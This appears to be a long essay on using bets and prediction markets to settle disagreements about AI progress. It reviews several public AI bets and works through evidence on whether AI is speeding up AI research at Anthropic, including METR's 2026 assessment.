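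The bet's terms also cover close results. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the two sides wait for the government's third estimate for that quarter, and later revisions don't reopen the bet. The main gap is that the parties agreed to use a neutral arbiter in a dispute but put off choosing one. Choosing an arbiter is easier while neither side knows whom that person would favor.

### The arithmetic of a bet

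A bet gives both sides a reason to write the criteria carefully, since a vague phrase can cost them money. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* explains that buyers can sell a contract before the outcome if its price has changed.

Suppose the invented researcher pays the skeptic 35 cents for a contract on the 500-hour project. If the project succeeds, the researcher gains 65 cents, and if it fails, the skeptic keeps the 35 cents.

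- The researcher, at 60%, expects to gain 0.6 × 65 − 0.4 × 35 = 25 cents.
- The skeptic, at 11%, expects to gain 0.89 × 35 − 0.11 × 65 = 24 cents.

A buyer's expected gain is the buyer's probability minus the price, and a seller's is the price minus the seller's probability. Both therefore expect to gain at any price between 11 and 60 cents, although one will lose what the other wins. If the true probability were 43%, the figure from pooling their evidence, then at a price of 35 cents the researcher would gain 8 cents on average and the skeptic would lose 8.

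In a private bet, a person who risks *a* dollars to win *b* dollars breaks even if the probability of winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*). MacAskill's side risks $60,000 to win $240,000, so it should accept the bet if it gives explosive growth more than a 20% chance. From the bet, we can infer only that its estimate is probably above 20%, so it could be 25% or 90%.

### What bets about AI have settled

The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his labor economics midterm, and it got a D. In January 2023 he and Barnett, who then worked at Epoch AI, bet $500 each on whether an AI system would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by January 30, 2029. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) explained that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly oversold, so he expected the same of AI. He grades the exams himself, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, who may replace a faulty exam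 with an earlier one.

Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, an A and the equivalent of fourth place in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year and a B within three years. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he admitted that "base rates have clearly failed me", but refused to concede because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. He had suspected that GPT-4 had seen his answers in training, though friends assured him it hadn't. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 74 out of 90 on a new exam that autumn, where 50 was enough for an A. The bet formally runs until 2029, but it had already changed Caplan's view of what AI could do in an exam. He remained sceptical about its effect on the economy, and later bet that AI would take decades to have dramatic effects.

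Barnett has also bet against short timelines. In 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, with stakes of up to $1,000. They would lose if two or more of seven milestones occurred before 2026. The milestones included high scores on several benchmarks, a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal, a robot that reliably unloads a dishwasher, and a Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the deadline, because he no longer expected to win except on a technicality.

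He had relied on other people's descriptions of the MATH benchmark as very hard. When he read the problems, he judged that about 80% needed only routine methods. He moved his median date for AI to transform human life from about 2070 to 2047, still far later than his opponents expected. About three years after the offer, a reader noted that the benchmark and mathematics milestones had been met, but the robot and Tesla ones had not. Someone who doubted AI's progress on physical work could therefore lose the bet even if that doubt proved correct.

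Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who warns that AI may destroy humanity, bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, with no money at stake. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit", because 16% is twice 8% and one bit is a likelihood ratio of 2. If no AI did, Christiano's 92% against Yudkowsky's 84% would be worth only about 0.13 bits.

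In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six IMO problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that three former medalists graded OpenAI's answers. Google's result was official, according to Willison (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Both systems missed problem 6. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which is usually problem 6. The results therefore counted against his medal forecast but supported his forecast about the hardest problem.

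The deadline was also unclear. Christiano wrote in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the two had sometimes written "end of 2025" and sometimes meant before the 2025 Olympiad. A system that first reached the standard in October would have met only the first deadline, but the medal came in July.

Christiano had written beforehand that losing might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That would double the odds, the same factor of 2 as in the bet. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that models had nearly reached this level already. Google had announced in May that its model solved a medium-hard problem from the American Olympiad, so forecasters should not have waited for the medal to change their minds.

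### Ten tasks and a normal economy

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, made a broader bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if he lost, and Brundage would give $20,000, so Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

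One task, which is close to the invented project, requires a system to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or from conversations with a non-expert. "Bug-free" is a very high standard, and nobody can prove it by using a program for a while. Other tasks involve following films, learning video games, and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. Three require Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human involvement. Brundage can miss only two of the ten tasks, so he needs AI systems to complete at least one of these three. The judges may have to decide whether any of the mathematical proofs of 2026 count as a paradigm-shifting scientific discovery.

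The judges have broad discretion, may take months, and can count a task as feasible even if no system has attempted it. That way Brundage isn't penalized if nobody saw a reason to build an AI screenwriter, but it reopens the argument over what AI is "able to" do. After publishing the terms, the two also had to clarify them, adding a standard for the length and quality of obituaries and limiting the task of translating mathematical proofs into code to twenty suitable papers. The bet is still open. Both have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the outcome affects only the choice of charity.

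In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would remain "normal" for three years. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributed to *AI 2027*. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer complained that people ask skeptics to take predictions about AI seriously without present evidence. In a passage that Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer said he chose economic measures because they are objective, whereas terms like AGI let people "move the goalposts endlessly".

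Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists deBoer's seventeen conditions, all of which must hold on February 14, 2029, for him to win. For example, unemployment must not exceed 18%, output must not be more than 35% higher or 30% lower, and no official job category may lose half its jobs. These limits are so wide that output could grow by 10% a year for three years and deBoer would still win, although Alexander could reasonably call that a transformation. DeBoer said he had found it hard to set limits that a catastrophe unrelated to AI would not breach.

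Traders on Manifold, which uses play money, still gave him only a 61% chance that month. Some worried about the job categories. If "category" means a broad group such as healthcare support, a 50% loss would be extraordinary, but if it includes narrow occupations, one vulnerable job such as translation could lose him the bet. In an April copy of Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal*, this condition had the lowest price, 71%, and four others had prices of 86%, 85%, 85% and 78%. If the five were independent, the chance that all held would be 34%. The comparison with 61% is rough because the dates differ, but traders evidently expected the conditions to hold or fail together. The offer led to these prices but settled nothing between the two writers.

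### Long waits and less valuable money

A long wait can make a good bet unattractive. Suppose the invented skeptic and researcher must deposit their 65 and 35 cents until the contract pays, and could otherwise earn 4% a year above inflation. If the contract pays in two years, a dollar from it is worth about 92 cents today. Their expected gains fall to 17 and 20 cents, so both would still bet. If it pays in twenty years, that dollar is worth only 46 cents today. The skeptic would then expect to lose 24 cents and the researcher 8, so both would refuse even though they disagree as much as before.

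People can avoid this by not depositing anything, but then they have to trust each other for a long time. Moll and MacAskill's growth bet relies on the parties' reputations. Caplan also has a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that runs until the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level, and otherwise pays $1,000. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan promises to judge the result fairly himself. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated, no money changes hands, but a backup judge still names a winner.

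Adjusting for inflation doesn't help if the event changes how much people value money. Suppose the researcher expects a success to make everyone so rich that a dollar would be worth only half as much to them. The expected gain at 35 cents falls from 25 cents to 0.6 × 65 × ½ − 0.4 × 35 = 5.5 cents. People who expect this may stay out of a market even if they think its price is too low, so the price can understate the probability they assign. This hardly matters for one software project, but it could matter for explosive growth. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or catastrophic risks, which might value the money more if growth were explosive.

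Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if they win, so Caplan pays them first. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) gave $250 to Greg Colburn, who will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030. Caplan made a similar bet with Yudkowsky in 2017. Leaving interest aside, Colburn gains on average only if the chance of the world ending by then is above 50%. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% therefore has good reason to refuse these terms, even though they also have good reason to be worried.

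### When the result leaves the argument open

In June 2022 Alexander bet a commenter $100 that by June 2025 AI would learn to draw scenes with the right objects in the right relation to each other, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast. Alexander (2025) recounts that image generators tested in January 2024 still fell short, but that ChatGPT succeeded in 2025, so he won the bet. He took the result as evidence against the idea that AI only parrots its training data. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Marcus called this argument a "straw man" that didn't fully engage with the case against today's AI methods.

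Some criteria are too loosely related to the dispute to settle it. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash as at least two of these happening by the end of 2026: OpenAI's annual revenue falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, and Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue falls below $8.5 billion. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning more than 150 times its threshold. Many people would call a halving of share prices a crash, but that could happen without bringing any of these figures close to its threshold. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD* concerns American unemployment in 2027. A commenter there pointed out that AI could advance quickly while firms kept hiring, so low unemployment would not show that AI progress had been slow.

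Before betting, each side should write down what it would conclude from a win and from a loss, as Christiano did. If the skeptic in the invented example would dismiss an accepted project as a lucky choice of client, the two sides should change the rules for choosing clients before they bet. They might also find that the skeptic would hardly update on one success but would update on eight in ten.

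### Nearer indicators and conditional questions

An indicator that resolves earlier gives people a chance to learn before the main deadline. Caplan changed his mind about exams three months into a six-year bet. For the 500-hour project, one such indicator is claim C from the previous section, which says that by the end of 2027 an AI system will complete at least half of a set of 100-hour projects with changing requirements. The researcher gives this an 80% chance and the skeptic 20%.

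At 50 cents, a contract on C gives each side an expected gain of 30 cents, which is more than either expects from the contract on the 500-hour project, and it pays a year sooner. The earlier contract would also make the later one easier to trade. If C held and the price of the 500-hour contract rose from 35 to 50 cents, the researcher could sell at a profit without waiting for the project. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed shortening the wait another way, by replacing one long bet with a series of two-year contracts.

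However, a nearer indicator can be easier to reach than the outcome people care about, as Barnett's benchmark milestones were. Even after a success on C, the skeptic would give the 500-hour project a 35% chance and the researcher would give it 70%.

They can isolate this remaining disagreement with a conditional bet. They trade a contract on the 500-hour project at 50 cents, but cancel the trade and return the money if C fails. If C holds, the researcher expects to gain 20 cents and the skeptic 15. Before they know whether C holds, their expected gains are only 16 and 3 cents, because the researcher gives C an 80% chance and the skeptic gives it 20%. The skeptic may therefore negotiate the terms carelessly, even though they would matter a great deal if C held.

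Readers can easily overlook that a forecast is conditional. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date they gave, assuming that happens, was 2050. For someone who gave both answers, the chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, so their overall median date is later than 2050. With a conditional bet, if C fails, both sides get their money back without learning whether a system that could do 100-hour projects would soon manage 500-hour ones.

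## A worked case: is AI speeding up AI research?

During 2026, skeptics and researchers disagreed about whether AI systems had begun to speed up AI research. The answer affects nearly every other forecast of AI progress, but the laboratories hold most of the evidence.

### Several speed-ups under one name

People quoted numbers that measured different things. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

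METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled output. Others at METR disagreed. His assumption is doubtful, because the amount of code grew much faster than the number of releases among GitHub developers who adopted AI tools.

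Employees' impressions of their own productivity are a different kind of evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a claim that one Anthropic model made employees four times as productive. Taken literally, this means that AI assistance helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee, working without AI, could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

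Even a real fourfold gain in employees' productivity would not make AI progress four times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If research output equaled the square root of labor times computing power, for example, four times the labor would give twice the output with the same computing power, and Kwa's minimum of twice the labor would give 1.4 times. So a researcher who says that employees are four times as productive and a skeptic who says that progress has at most doubled could both be right about the same company.

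### What each side had before November

Anthropic's February risk report included a section on automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the answers were little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the granularity of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how badly calibrated such answers tend to be. It also thought the argument left out the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI systems automated it fully. Much of the other evidence was private too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

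In June Anthropic released more figures. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test of making training code run faster, a May 2025 model achieved about a threefold speedup, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. The speedup is less relevant to the skeptic's doubts than the gain on poorly specified tasks, because a program's speed is easy to check. But nobody outside Anthropic had audited either figure, and the company had filed to go public days before releasing them.

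Anthropic was more cautious in its August risk report. According to Benzinga (2026), it said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI doubled its speed. It also lowered its confidence in this judgment, because its models now scored too high on its most concrete tests for further improvement to show.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report was less reassuring than the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the factor was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public report learned only that the factor was below two, not how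 close to two it was.

The factor of two mattered because Anthropic had made it a warning threshold. Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, by which time Anthropic plans to have stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

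By late September, Anthropic's published estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi. That was already above the 1.15 to 1.3 times Greenblatt had expected for the year.

The skeptics' best evidence came from OpenAI and Google. In September OpenAI published monthly data on how often its agents completed research tasks of different lengths, and Google DeepMind later released a similar chart. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses these data and a November update from OpenAI to estimate 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam compares these with horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the index. Extrapolating from this gives a horizon 33 times as long as the estimate for OpenAI and 41 times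 as long as the one for Google.

Experts work up to ten times as fast as the programmers METR timed, which explains part of that gap. Dividing 33 by ten still leaves a factor of about three, probably because real work is messy. Naam's evidence is strong against the claim that agents can do long research tasks alone, but weaker against the claim that they speed up research, because someone who hands over forty fifteen-minute tasks a week and gets usable results saves up to ten hours.

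### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, and METR published its assessment on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. The staff saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and headcount, and internal surveys. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

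METR had a reason to expect little acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the assessment, explains that AI research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power. A large acceleration would therefore probably require remarkable growth in some other input. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

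METR's central measurement was the 1.9-fold faster growth in test scores described earlier. Its confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only statistical uncertainty within one method. When METR varied choices such as which benchmarks to include, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. After weighing the private evidence as well, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

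METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this figure very uncertain. If the figure is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would have been about 1.18 times the old one. AI then makes research about 1.6 times (1.9/1.18) as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic's threshold is therefore ambiguous, because progress may be close to twice as fast as in the past without being close to twice as fast as it would be without AI.

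The employees' estimate in the Slack polls, about 12 times, was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR gave it little weight. In the square-root illustration, a true twelvefold gain in labor would have made progress about 3.5 times as fast, far more than the test scores show. METR had also distrusted the survey behind the February report, whose argument it found too reassuring, so it seems to discount employees' impressions whichever conclusion they support.

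METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this assessment because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Its list also omits the obstacle a skeptic would probably name first, judgment on work with no clear measure of success. METR reported some signs that AI systems would soon contribute more through fully autonomous work, not just as assistants.

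### What readers could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the key evidence. But it could not stop METR from publishing its main conclusions about risk. METR also described what kinds of evidence were missing and acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

McCandlish defended the redactions in his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. Naam called the redactions irresponsible and noted that OpenAI had published detailed figures. McCandlish gives a good reason for hiding methods, but it is less convincing for a plain success rate, because a competitor could learn little from it about how to improve.

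McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy. Rodriguez reports that the company has since said in its share-sale filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. The statement agrees with METR's conclusion, but it adds less evidence than a second independent study would, because both draw on Anthropic's data and the company's statement is partly a forecast.

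### A steeper line or a single jump

The philosopher Toby Ord made what Rodriguez considers the strongest objection. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-time gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. For example, suppose the index used to rise ten points a year and rose 19 in the past year. If five of those points came from the larger run, the underlying rise was 14, or 1.4 times the old rate.

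Models finished after the jump can help decide between the two readings. If there was only a jump, later models should improve at about the old rate and gradually lower the estimate. METR had three unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October. Infobae reports that including newer models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. This is only weak evidence against a pure jump, because three models over about four months don't establish much of a trend.

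METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or it may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than they did. Todd similarly points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue can grow very fast as it takes customers from OpenAI, without revenue across the industry speeding up as much. A skeptic forecasting AI in general should therefore give the 1.4 figure more weight than someone forecasting Anthropic.

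The cause is also in dispute. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. A new method has also sped up progress before. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before such models were on sale, so part of the later speed-up may come from the benefit of reasoning models spreading through the whole period.

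If progress is 1.4 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the difference, AI makes research about 1.3 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is the top of Greenblatt's original range, if he meant the same quantity, but he still decided he had been seriously wrong. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were just the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic had left unredacted, and not the main reason for its conclusion. He may be right, but readers cannot judge his reply without trusting METR. Rodriguez also mentions an economist, Karthik Tadepalli, who tried to cast doubt on the result using public data and ended up convinced by it.

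### From twice as fast to runaway progress

If the pace of AI research doubles, it won't necessarily keep rising. Rodriguez describes a possible future in which two years of progress take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. The table compares this future with two slower ones that also fit the first year. The speeds are illustrative multiples of the old pace.

| Speed over successive rounds | Months for each two years' worth of progress | Total for eight years' worth |
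|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 months |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 12, 8, 6, 4.8 | about 31 months |
| 2, 4, 8, 16 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 22.5 months |

METR's measurement covers the first round, which is the same in every row. In the last row, all later rounds together would take less than another year, however many there were, so the speed would have to stop doubling at some point, and nobody knows how soon. METR thinks there is a significant risk of still faster acceleration because it saw no clear bottleneck. That is a reason to take the last two rows seriously, but it doesn't show how likely either one is.

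Greenblatt called the assessment a big update toward superintelligence within one to two years, and Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that companies build it within the next year. The assessment supports their view that research has already sped up. Their forecasts also depend on research continuing to speed up, and on progress in well-specified tasks carrying over to everything else a superintelligence would have to do.

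### How far each side should move

The hypothetical skeptic and researcher can each make two forecasts for the 500-hour project, one assuming that Anthropic's progress is at least 1.5 times as fast as before and one assuming that it isn't. Suppose METR would report a doubling 80% of the time in the first case and 20% of the time in the second, a likelihood ratio of 4. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

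| | Skeptic | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the faster pace, before METR's assessment | 25% | 75% |
| Chance of the project if the faster pace is real | 20% | 70% |
| Chance of the project if it isn't | 8% | 30% |
| Forecast for the project, before | 11% | 60% |
| Chance of the faster pace, after | 57% | 92% |
| Forecast for the project, after | 15% | 67% |

The skeptic should go from doubting the speed-up to thinking it more likely than not, but the skeptic's forecast for the project moves only four points. The gap between the two project forecasts widens slightly, from 49 points to 52, because the researcher thinks a faster pace matters more to the project than the skeptic does.

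The ratio of 4 depends on how much one trusts METR, since readers can't inspect most of the evidence. METR took no payment for the work, and its team had not expected much acceleration, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the result. But Anthropic supplied the data and the two employees who helped METR most. Its commercial interest is mixed, because fast progress attracts investors while crossing the threshold brings costly obligations. A more suspicious skeptic might use a ratio of 2, which would put the chance of the faster pace at 40% and lower the project forecast from 15% to 13%.

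So distrust of METR makes little difference to the skeptic's forecast for the project, which would rise only to 20% even if the skeptic were certain of the faster pace. It matters more whether fast progress on easily checked tasks carries over to a project with a client. If it doesn't, the index overstates real improvement. But the index may also understate it, since Rodriguez reports that AI systems' mathematics scores have not been improving much faster than before, even though the systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

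The researcher should change their forecast less, and in some cases not at all. An insider who had already seen Anthropic's scores would count them twice by going from 60% to 67%. A researcher who thought progress was eight times as fast because there was eight times as much code, or 12 times as fast because employees felt 12 times as productive, should lower that estimate to about twice as fast.

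### Three tests for 2027

The two sides could learn more from results that don't depend on trusting one company. The thresholds below are suggestions, and results between them would favor neither side.

| Test | Deadline | Favors the skeptic | Favors the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up on an open-ended research task, new model against Fable 5 | June 30, 2027 | Below 1.15 times | Above 1.5 times |
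| Growth in test scores of Anthropic's public models, against the rate before October 2025 | October 31, 2027 | Below 1.4 times | Above 1.9 times |
| Length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time | Data for October 2027 | Under 30 minutes | Over 2 hours |

METR has already tried a version of the first test in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, each with a randomly assigned Anthropic model, either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Giving everyone a model avoids the problem of developers who refuse to work without one, but it also means the study can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

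The pilot's task has one easily measured result, and the skeptic already expects AI to do well on that kind of work. The 2027 test should therefore use a task such as designing an experiment, graded by experts who don't know which model each participant used. With a speed-up of 1.5 times, participants using the newer model would take about 5 hours and 20 minutes to match the quality that those using the older model reach in eight hours.

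The second test would help distinguish a steeper line from a single jump. It should cover only models released after October 2026, so that it doesn't count the gain from Mythos again, and use an index that Epoch AI calculates instead of Anthropic's own. The two sides should agree on the method beforehand, because METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. They should also cancel the test if Anthropic pauses training for more than two months. Amodei has called for the industry to slow down, and a deliberate pause would look like evidence for the skeptic even if AI were speeding up research as much as ever.

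The third test is about the messy work that the index leaves out. If the horizon doubled every four months from Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026, it would reach about 2 hours and 8 minutes a year later, compared with 32 minutes if it doubled only once. The test would require OpenAI to keep publishing the data and let an outside group check them. It would also require the same calculation in both years, because OpenAI revised its method between September and November and Naam then made his own adjustments.
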